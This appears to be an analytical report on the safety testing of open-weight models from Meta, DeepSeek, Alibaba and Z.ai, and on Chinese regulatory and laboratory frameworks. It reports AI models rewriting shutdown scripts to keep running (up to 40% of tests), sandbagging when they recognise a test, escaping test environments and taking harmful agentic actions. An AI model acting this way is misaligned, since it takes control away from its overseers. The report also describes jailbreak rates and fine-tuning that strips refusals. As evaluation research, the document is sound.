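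The inference works only if Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark 1.0 in the field being assessed. Glimmer's card contains no cyber scores, but it describes a model built to use tools, work through long tasks and recover from failed steps, all of which are useful in hacking. Meta made this comparison with 1.0 although version 1.1, for which it could not rule out a high cyber rating, had come out a month earlier. The inference would fail if Glimmer were better at hacking than 1.0, even if it were worse than 1.1. Glimmer's lower general ability makes this unlikely, but Meta could have checked by running Cybench on it.

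The stronger model's rating must also hold without safeguards that the weaker model lacks. In chemistry and biology, Muse Spark's final rating was moderate only because Meta AI refused dangerous requests and Meta monitored its users. Those protections run on Meta's servers and don't cover Glimmer, which can be downloaded. Meta tested Glimmer in both fields rather than carrying over Muse Spark's rating.

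For cybersecurity, Meta says Muse Spark's moderate rating was based only on what the model could do, so the inference doesn't depend on any safeguard. One small reservation is that the cyber scores could understate the model's ability if it refused some of the hacking tasks. Meta's summary table lists those scores under the ordinary model, which has trained refusals, rather than the helpful-only version. That label may be imprecise, since some of the chemical and biological scores in the same table came from the helpful-only version.

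Fine-tuning is a more serious problem. Suppose a single number could measure hacking ability, and call the level at which a model becomes high risk T. Let S be Muse Spark's tested ability and G be Glimmer's. Meta's argument is that G < S < T. But an attacker can fine-tune Glimmer and raise its ability by some amount f, so the weights are only safe to release if

G + f < T.

This doesn't follow from Meta's argument. To use invented numbers, suppose T is 60, Muse Spark is at 50 and Glimmer is at 40. If fine-tuning adds 10 points, Glimmer reaches 50 and stays below the threshold. If it adds 25, Glimmer reaches 65, which is above both the threshold and Muse Spark, the model that was supposed to set an upper limit on Glimmer's risk.

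Nobody can put numbers on all of these quantities, but there is some evidence. Meta gave a "moderate" rating to a model that scored 65.4% on Cybench and could not rule out "high" for one that scored 92.9%. If Cybench were the only test, T would lie between those two scores. As for f, OpenAI found that training gpt-oss for cybersecurity made little difference, which suggests that Meta's cyber rating for Glimmer is probably right. But this was one team's work on one model, and the same team found that training in biology made a large difference.

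Muse Spark's Cybench score also counts only first attempts, but someone running Glimmer at home can let it try the same problem hundreds of times.

Meta could have made the inference much stronger by maliciously fine-tuning Muse Spark. If the fine-tuned Muse Spark had stayed below the threshold, Meta would only have had to argue that fine-tuning wouldn't lift Glimmer above it. One expensive experiment on the strongest model could then have covered several weaker ones. Meta had no reason to do this in April, when it assumed users would never have the weights, but by August it was using the April result to support an open release.

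The inference is weakest for loss of control, because that risk depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do, and a less capable model does not necessarily behave better. In a test of whether models take harmful actions when working as agents, Muse Spark 1.0 did so 47.7% of the time. Meta reports a rate of 1.1% for the more capable version 1.1. Muse Spark's behaviour is therefore poor evidence about Glimmer's, which users can also change through fine-tuning.

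Meta's reasoning about Muse Spark relied partly on the claim that the model could not undermine automated monitoring. A copy of Glimmer on someone's laptop may not be monitored at all. The moderate rating may still be correct, because Glimmer's limited ability restricts how much damage it could do on its own.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is far larger than Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) puts it at 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) cautions that the claim in Meta's title rests on the company's own tests. The model scored 76.4 to Kimi K3's 85 in one coding test but beat Kimi K3 in a test of choosing and using tools.

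Readers have some reason to ask which version of a model produced such scores. Williams says that Meta reported Llama 4 results from versions specially tuned for prominent benchmarks, then released different versions.

Meta built Muse Spark Open on Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside the controls on Meta's own services, according to a SiliconANGLE account relayed by Arab 48. The extra training should help ordinary users and businesses that run the model without filters. Meta had already made Muse Spark much harder to jailbreak between versions 1.0 and 1.1, when the success rate of attacks in one set of tests fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. But the extra training would hinder malicious fine-tuning only if it removed dangerous knowledge or made refusals unusually hard to undo.

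Meta's position in the market changed between April and October. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 September that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights. Meta then launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it also kept closed. By the time Meta released Muse Spark Open, the version it was based on was no longer the company's best model.

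This fits the policy that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described in October. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, which cites Bloomberg, he said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but still wanted to offer good open alternatives. He also expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted the centre of their development to stay in the United States.

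As a safety policy, this has an obvious weakness, because a model remains just as useful for making a weapon after its developer has a better one. Waiting can still help because it gives defenders time to prepare, and because other open models may catch up, which reduces the risk that the release adds. How much it helps depends on what the older model can do and what other models people can download.

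In July, Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity. Muse Spark Open descends from version 1.2. Unless Meta made either model considerably weaker in these fields, Muse Spark Open has abilities that Meta treated as potentially high risk, without the monitoring that helped lower the July ratings.

Meta could defend the release by arguing that Muse Spark Open adds little to what attackers can already do with Kimi K3, which is available to download. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53.2% in molecular biology, 61.9% on human pathogens and 52.0% in virology, each within six points of the Kimi K3 score reported on Glimmer's card. The argument is reasonable for these areas if Muse Spark Open performs similarly. But Meta would have to explain why an available open model should affect its decision in October, since in April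 one matched Muse Spark on the bottleneck tasks and the rating did not change.

Neither Arab 48 nor TechCentral.ie reports a risk rating for Muse Spark Open or a test of a modified variant. In April, Meta committed to publishing additional reports if it deployed Muse Spark in substantially different contexts or released versions with different risks. It published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) in June for a new mode within Meta AI, and another report in July for version 1.1, both much smaller changes than publishing the weights.

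The open release also removes Meta's reasons for two omissions in April. Meta had left out malicious fine-tuning because users did not have the weights, which they now have. It had postponed a full assessment of new biological weapons until a future deployment called for one, and an open release seems to call for one as clearly as any deployment could. By the reasoning in its April report, Meta would need to fine-tune Muse Spark Open for dangerous tasks, repeat the bottleneck tests on the fine-tuned model, and carry out the postponed assessment.

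## What DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish about their own models

Any argument that a new open-weight model adds little risk depends on which models people can already download, and many of the strongest of those come from Chinese developers. DeepSeek has published detailed safety tests of its R1 model, which show that R1 resisted jailbreaks almost entirely because of filters on DeepSeek's own servers. Alibaba has released filters for others to run, and Z.ai has published scores from a multiple-choice test. None of these tests used a maliciously fine-tuned copy of the developer's model.

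### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. Its peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* in September with a safety report in the supplementary material. The team took some of the report's scores from a public leaderboard in April. DeepSeek may have run other tests earlier, but it collected these scores too late for them to affect the release.

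To teach R1 to avoid harmful answers, DeepSeek used a second model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored R1's whole response, including the reasoning, and R1's training rewarded higher scores. DeepSeek used such rewards, for both helpfulness and safety, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. With more steps, R1 might have learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

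DeepSeek's own app and API add what the company calls a risk control system. It first compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the system sends the question and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. One standard covers advice on hacking and on making weapons, drugs and controlled biochemicals. Others cover topics such as profanity, local law and lottery predictions. The system withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation.

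Guo and colleagues tested R1 with and without this system, which makes their report unusually useful for judging an open-weight model. They wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They also combined the questions with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95% of a sample.

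| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
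| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

With jailbreaks, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 20 times as often as R1 behind DeepSeek's filters. The filtered service was slightly safer with jailbreaks than with plain questions, perhaps because their wording triggered the keyword list more often. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without those filters, shown in the first row of the table, and doesn't need to retrain it to get harmful answers.

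DeepSeek concludes that R1's built-in safety is "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That fairly describes the results for plain questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. The comparison is also uneven, because the figures for closed models include any filters their developers run. DeepSeek attributes the weakness of open models to people running them locally without such filters. This can't be the whole explanation, because V3 and Qwen2.5, which are also open models, did about as well as GPT-4o or only slightly worse. R1 was much easier to jailbreak than V3, although DeepSeek built both from the same base model.

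The company also writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, which is accurate for DeepSeek's own service but not for the weights alone. With the service's risk control, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions, a lower share than Claude or o1. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the highest share of any model in the comparison.

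### How benchmark averages hide the difference

DeepSeek also reports scores on six public safety benchmarks, which make R1 look much safer. R1 averages 95.0% with DeepSeek's risk control filters and 85.9% without them, compared with 94.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the filters for only one benchmark, HarmBench, which includes adversarial requests and questions about copyright. R1's HarmBench score falls from 89.3% to 35.0% without the filters. The average falls by only nine points because DeepSeek uses the same scores for the other five benchmarks in both averages.

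DeepSeek says that R1 did poorly on HarmBench's questions about intellectual property, for example by supplying the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. The in-house results for illegal behaviour suggest that copyright is only part of the problem, though an assessor concerned with weapons could reasonably ignore the song lyrics.

R1's unfiltered HarmBench safety score rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the model's reasoning. This suggests that R1 often worked through harmful material before giving an acceptable final answer. Anyone running the weights can read that reasoning, even if a company hides it from its own customers.

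To see whether R1 was less safe in some languages, the team translated its test questions into 50 languages. It awarded five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 85.9% of the available points with risk control and 74.2% without, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%. Because a refusal earns almost full marks, the score measures whether a model avoids unsafe answers, but not whether it could help an attacker.

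The safety report includes no measurement of R1's ability to help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, but it did not test how workable they were. It also did not test a fine-tuned copy, though it acknowledges that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections.

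DeepSeek also released several smaller models that it trained to imitate R1. They are much easier to run at home, but the tables in the safety report don't include them. R1's results are a poor guide to theirs, since a smaller model may contain less knowledge about dangerous subjects and also refuse less often.

DeepSeek mainly advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar risk control system, adapted to their own standards. This would be fairly easy, because DeepSeek published the full instructions it gives V3, and V3 is also open-weight. Like Meta's filters for Llama, such a system protects the public from a careless business but not from an attacker.

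### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek published no comparable tests when it described its next major generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report of more than 50 pages, covers two open-weight models, the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Its sections on training after the initial stage, evaluation and limitations contain no safety tests. The weights were already available to download, so DeepSeek's description of the models as a preview makes no difference to the risk.

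DeepSeek's published evaluations cover mathematics, programming, web search, Chinese writing and office work. The company also asked 85 of its staff whether they would use V4-Pro as their main coding model. V4-Pro ranked 23rd among human competitors on the programming site Codeforces. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed that of the best closed models by roughly three to six months.

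Those results are a reason to test the model's hacking ability, since a model that programs well may also be good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. They can't replace such a test, because a programming contest has a clear problem and a correct answer, while an attack on a network involves searching for weaknesses, recovering from mistakes and avoiding detection.

DeepSeek's account of how it trained V4 also leaves unclear how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. The company trained more than ten specialist models, in areas such as mathematics, coding, work as an agent and following instructions, and then taught a single model to imitate them all. If none of the specialists had learned to refuse such requests, the final model could have weak refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't describe how it handled this.

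Outsiders know equally little about the data used in V4's initial training, which makes it hard to judge whether DeepSeek filtered out hazardous material. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives DeepSeek zero both for disclosing its main public datasets and for identifying its web crawler.

Press reports suggest that DeepSeek continued testing for safety after R1. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of "frontier" risks, meaning those posed by the most advanced models, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The evaluation covered risks to public safety and social stability. The sources gave no details of its scope or timing, and DeepSeek did not comment.

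This is weak evidence because it comes from anonymous sources through a second publication. Even if the account is correct, it leaves unclear which model DeepSeek tested, whether the tests included biology or hacking, and whether anyone removed the model's refusals before testing. "Social stability" could also refer to political content, which has little to do with catastrophic misuse.

### An assessment that DeepSeek paid for

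Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, gives a much fuller account of a later version. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on the outcome. These are better terms than METR had when it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, because METR had to submit its account for approval.

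Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI had written its open-weight guidelines with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and this may complicate the comparison. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas.

The main concerns were biology and hacking. V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought the model might help people who lacked the knowledge to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. The model could also help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

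Concordia AI ran the tests with and without guardrails, the filters that a host adds around a model. The model broke safety rules much more often without them. Adaptive jailbreaks, which an attacker adjusts in response to the model's answers, lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. As with R1, much of the protection came from safeguards that are lost when someone downloads the model.

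Guardrails also reduced how often the model resisted being shut down. In tests, it rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The 40% rate is close to one from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that took no money from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that a newer model, V4.1 Flash-1017, disabled shutdown software in 39% of Fangcun's tests after a warning, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown.

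The version without guardrails is a reasonable stand-in for the weights as shipped. It still has its trained refusals, so it is not a modified variant. Concordia AI worked through an API without access to the model's internals, so it could not have fine-tuned the model this way. The assessment is incomplete by the standard of its own guidelines, which take fine-tuning into account. The weights were public and Concordia AI could in principle have used them, although retraining a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have been expensive.

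The omission probably matters most in biology, where fine-tuning changed gpt-oss's results most. Concordia AI did check its records for refusals that might have lowered the capability scores. This makes it less likely that V4 Pro looked weak only because it declined to answer, but it doesn't show how much the model could learn.

Concordia AI's results support an argument about marginal risk. If GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are more capable in the dangerous areas and already available, an attacker gains little from V4 Pro. This holds only if fine-tuning wouldn't make V4 Pro more capable than those two models, and if they were safe to release.

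The timing also limits what the assessment could change. DeepSeek seems to number its versions by release date, since V4.1 Flash-1017 came out on 17 October. If so, V4 Pro 0813 came out on 13 August, fifteen weeks before Concordia AI published its findings. DeepSeek could have seen some of the findings sooner, but outsiders had to decide whether to use the model before they were published.

On 4 December, eight days after the assessment came out, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had published a risk-management framework for future releases. The framework restricts opening the weights of its most capable models, a significant commitment for a company known for open release. Its practical effect will depend on whether DeepSeek tests the hosted service or the weights alone against the conditions. For example,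 if the limit had been 10% unsafe answers under jailbreaks, R1 would have passed easily as a hosted service but failed badly as a set of weights.

### Alibaba's separate filters

Alibaba's Qwen team has put some of its safety work into separate models that check other models' inputs and outputs. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes these models, which come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and support up to 119 languages and dialects. Anyone can use them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

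Each filter sorts text into safe, controversial or unsafe. The middle category lets hosts choose how strict to be. For example, a children's education service might block controversial answers that a news archive would allow. One version reads a complete prompt or answer before classifying it. The other, Stream Qwen3Guard, checks an answer as the model generates it, so a host can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

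The Qwen team reports that these filters match or beat earlier ones in English, Chinese and other languages. It measures this with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful material a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. For example, a filter that catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.9. The score is useful to a host, but it measures the filter and not the Qwen model behind it. If an attacker runs the model without the filter, all 100 harmful prompts reach it.

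Small, free filters that work in many languages should make ordinary services safer, particularly those run by companies that couldn't build their own. But like Llama Guard, they don't show whether the model's weights are dangerous if misused.

Casper and colleagues found no mention in the Qwen3 report of testing after malicious fine-tuning. DeepSeek's tests of the older Qwen2.5 72B give some evidence about refusals. Apart from DeepSeek's own filtered systems, the model had the highest average on the six public benchmarks, at 95.3%, yet it gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of questions that used ready-made jailbreaks.

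### Z.ai's multiple-choice tests

Z.ai has reported safety scores for its GLM models since at least 2024, but the test it chose has little to do with misuse. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports that GLM-4's developers removed risky examples from the data they used to align the model, then tested it on SafetyBench and found it about as safe overall as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. *GLM-4.5* (2025) used the same benchmark.

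SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, covering ethics, illegal activities, mental and physical health, offensive language, privacy and bias. Overall, GLM-4.5 answered 89.87% correctly, compared with 90.48% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 89.71% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The highest and lowest scores differ by about 90 questions, so the three models are practically level.

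A multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise safe behaviour. In an invented example, a man wants to store petrol in his kitchen, and the model gets the mark if it picks the one reply out of four that warns him about fire. A model could answer every such question correctly and still explain how to make a firebomb when asked. The developers of GLM-4 describe the section on illegal activities as a test of "basic knowledge of law".

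Z.ai goes further in the GLM-4.5 report and treats a score of 90.97% in that section as evidence that the model is good at preventing responses related to illegal activities. The test can't show this, because the model never has to refuse anything. A copy of GLM-4.5 fine-tuned to stop refusing might well get almost the same score, since the fine-tuning needn't remove its knowledge of the law.

Kimi K2 answered nine in ten SafetyBench questions correctly, but the later Kimi K2.5 refused only 21% of the harmful biology prompts Meta gave it. The comparison is inexact because the models are different versions, but it suggests that a SafetyBench score reveals very little about how a model handles dangerous requests.

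Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes red-teaming the model with automatically generated adversarial prompts, including jailbreaks, and compares the results with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. This test is more relevant than SafetyBench because the model has to respond to an actual request. Like DeepSeek's tests of R1, though, it measures whether the released model refuses, not what the model could do for someone who had removed the refusals.

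Z.ai has been more active in discussing how companies should release open models than you would expect from its test scores. Under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, it signed the same international commitment as Meta in May 2024. It also helped write the guidelines by Tse and colleagues, and gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3.

Outsiders can take that early access as evidence that somebody tested the model, but not that it was safe. Z.ai would need to publish its rating of GLM-5.3 (green, yellow or red) and the test results for a fine-tuned copy before outsiders could check whether it followed its own guidelines.

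### What silence can and can't show

DeepSeek's tests of R1, Moonshot's red-teaming of Kimi K2 and Concordia AI's assessment are public, so readers can debate their methods. DeepSeek may also have carried out a reported frontier-risk evaluation, but nobody outside the company can examine it. The technical report for the first release of V4 contains no evidence of safety testing.

Companies in the last two groups may have tested their models without publishing the results. How strongly silence suggests that a company did no testing depends on how often companies publish the tests they run. Suppose 50 of 100 developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If 40 of those 50 publish their results, 60 developers are silent, and 10 of them, or one in six, have tested. If only 5 publish, 95 are silent and 45 of them have tested. That is nearly half, close to the share among all 100 developers,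 so silence is almost no evidence that a developer did no testing.

China may be closer to the second case. Chang and Hsiao attribute the secrecy to Beijing's cautious approach to AI risk, which they say leads companies to keep such information confidential. A company in that position could have a thorough evaluation and still think it unwise to publish. DeepSeek has not confirmed this explanation. Official caution also does not prevent all disclosure, since DeepSeek later paid for a public assessment that discusses biological weapons risks and hacking.

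Safety concerns also justify some secrecy, as they did for OpenAI's fine-tuning recipe, but OpenAI still published the scores, baselines and its conclusion. A Chinese developer could do the same without releasing dangerous prompts.

R1 shows that judging a developer by what it hasn't published can be premature. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, but the report with its safety results didn't appear in *Nature* until that September, and part of the data did not exist at release. Peer review may have encouraged DeepSeek to include more about safety than it would have in an ordinary technical report, which would help explain why the V4 report has so little.

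Even so, an unpublished test is of limited use to anyone except the developer. The company may delay a release or strengthen the model's refusals because of the results. But a hospital can't use them to decide whether to prepare for new kinds of attack, nor can another developer use them to judge how much its own model would add to what people can already download.

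## Tests by Chinese research institutes and regulators

A company must file a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public, and a national standard sets out how to test the model's answers. The standard doesn't apply to a developer that only publishes weights. Chinese officials have warned since 2025 that criminals can retrain open models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, began publishing ratings of leading models' dangerous abilities that year. But the clearest call for tests of maliciously fine-tuned copies comes from a set of voluntary guidelines.

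### The content test behind the filing system

The filing system covers generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The standard that supports the system took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

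The standard lists 31 risks, and an answer passes if it contains none of them. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for sensitive services like medical advice.

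| What testers check | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% in each check |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main text requires the 90% mark, while an appendix of reference methods gives the sample sizes and refusal rates. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question. CAISI measures political censorship in its own tests.

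The pass marks apply to average scores across different subjects, so a model can fail badly on one subject and still pass. Suppose a company writes only the minimum number of questions on terrorism, and its model answers all of them badly but makes no other mistakes. Terrorism accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions in the first bank, so about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000, and the model would score about 97.5%. It accounts for 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse, or about 12 in a sample of 300, so the model would refuse about 96% and pass both tests.

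These scores are of little use for assessing catastrophic misuse. None of the 31 risks explicitly covers cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons, though a tester could count help with them as a threat to national security or as content prohibited by law. The test also counts bad answers without measuring how much each one would help an attacker.

The standard suits open-weight models well in one respect, because the score should apply to the weights as released. It defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so a filter like DeepSeek's risk control system shouldn't count towards the 90%. The score doesn't cover modified variants, because the tests of model output don't include fine-tuning. The question banks don't have to include jailbreaks either.

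### Why publishing weights falls outside the test

The standard applies to service providers, meaning organisations or individuals that offer content generation to the public through an app, website or API. If a laboratory uploads a model's weights and a travel company builds a public chatbot on them, the travel company is the provider and has to show that the model's answers pass. The laboratory becomes a provider only if it runs a public service of its own.

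DeepSeek runs an app, so the model in that app has to meet the standard. But the standard doesn't require developers to finish the tests before they upload the weights. A bad result could delay an app's filing in China while people everywhere download the model behind it.

Many of the other requirements work only while the provider still controls the model, and someone running downloaded weights on a private server can ignore them. The provider has to monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content, and assess the model again after important updates. Even when a model runs on a user's own device, the provider has to activate it through official channels, push security updates and keep safety logs.

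The rules on training data have a more lasting effect, because they influence what a model learns before anyone can download it. Providers must filter all their training data, and they may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. When testers check at least 4,000 items by hand, 96% must be clean. The filters look for the kinds of content on the standard's list, such as subversion or pornography, so an ordinary virology paper would pass, even though a model could learn something from it that helps with a weapon.

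CSET also questions how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given fierce competition and the rapid release of new models in China.

### What official frameworks say about modified models

TC260, the committee in charge of the standard, has also published an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The framework is broader than the filing test and explicitly covers open models.

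Version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). It describes how a flaw in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and warns that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Its only recommendation in response is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. The recommendation is especially weak against malicious fine-tuning, because a criminal who retrains a model changes it on purpose and may not need any flaw in the original.

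Version 2.0 also recommends that developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This would do more for open-weight models than the previous recommendation, although it applies to AI generally. The framework isn't binding.

Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on how intelligent the AI is, where people use it and how widely they use it. These criteria are practical for a hospital's diagnostic system, but a developer about to publish weights can measure only the model's intelligence and has to guess where and how widely people will use it.

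A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described the problem more precisely, warning that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticised closed models, because their developers design the safety rules alone and outsiders struggle to check them. Attackers may also alter a model's weights directly or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

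The same document refers to reports of models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse. A low score on a dangerous task could therefore come from a model that was hiding its ability. The document also refers to reports of models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores.

Tse and colleagues also cite TC260's recommendation that model providers and open-source communities agree on rules, tell users about the risks of downloaded models and specify prohibited uses. These steps depend on users' cooperation, so they would do little to stop a criminal.

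Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies drafted version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The regulator evidently knows that people can strip a model's safeguards, but the content test that supports its filing system still examines only models with those safeguards in place.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

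Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have a separate framework for judging whether a model could cause severe harm. They published the first version in 2025 and the second in July 2026. An assessor using the first version considers where people will run the model (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm with it (the threat source), and what the model can do (its enabling capability). For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is less dangerous on a bank's isolated test network than on a criminal's laptop.

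The assessor then checks the model against two lines in each field. The yellow line is an early warning that the developer should step up its precautions, and the red line marks an unacceptable outcome. Developers can release models that haven't reached the yellow line, known as the green zone, with ordinary safety measures. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. If a model is in the red zone, the developer may have to restrict its development as well as its release.

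In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab applied the first version of the framework to recent leading models in seven fields and found that none crossed a red line. The laboratory published an update under the same title in February 2026.

| Field | Ratings, July 2025 | Covered in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes, with more complex scenarios |
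| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes, with a focus on agents that expand their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | All green or yellow | Yes, including models persuading other models |
| Biological and chemical risks | All green or yellow | No |
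| Collusion between AI systems | All green or yellow | No |

The July 2025 cyber rating is out of date because models have become much better at hacking since then, and the laboratory moved to harder scenarios in its update. The update leaves out biological and chemical risks, which matters more for judging open-weight models, because biology is where OpenAI found that fine-tuning gpt-oss made a large difference.

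The laboratory ran its updated persuasion tests on newly released models, so the results came too late to prevent the publication of any open weights. It also tested ways to reduce the risks covered in the update, though for an open-weight model these would have to withstand tampering.

Other Chinese institutes are developing tests. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced a benchmark for the risks of advanced models (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, *ForesightSafety Bench*, 2026). Fangcun AI, also in Beijing, ran the shutdown tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating such risks lagged behind that of the United States, though they expected it to grow.

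### How the zones change for open weights

Tse and colleagues' guidelines for open-weight models, which accompany the second version of the Shanghai framework, call for restricted or staged release of models in the yellow zone. For that zone, the framework relies on checking users' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing how people deploy the model, but none of these measures works on downloaded weights.

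The guidelines also make the green zone harder to reach. A developer may publish weights in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and copies that have been "uncensored" or maliciously fine-tuned. The filing test doesn't assess such copies. The guidelines came out sixteen months after the July 2025 ratings, so a green rating from that time doesn't automatically meet the new definition. An assessor would first have to establish what risk fine-tuning could add.

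How much it could add depends on the attacker. Tse and colleagues describe four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine
- professional teams, which can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, with expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

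The minimum version of the filing test represents an ordinary user who hasn't looked up a jailbreak. OpenAI roughly imitated the last group when it fine-tuned gpt-oss.

The guidelines call it a necessary step for open release to test how a model behaves in the worst case, after malicious fine-tuning. A tester might also edit individual weights, merge the model with another, or compress it, to see whether it still refuses harmful requests. The result is still only an estimate of the worst case, because an outsider may think of an attack the testers didn't try.

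Under the guidelines, developers should also test again whenever they change how they release a model. A company that has assessed a hosted service can't rely on those results if it later publishes the weights.

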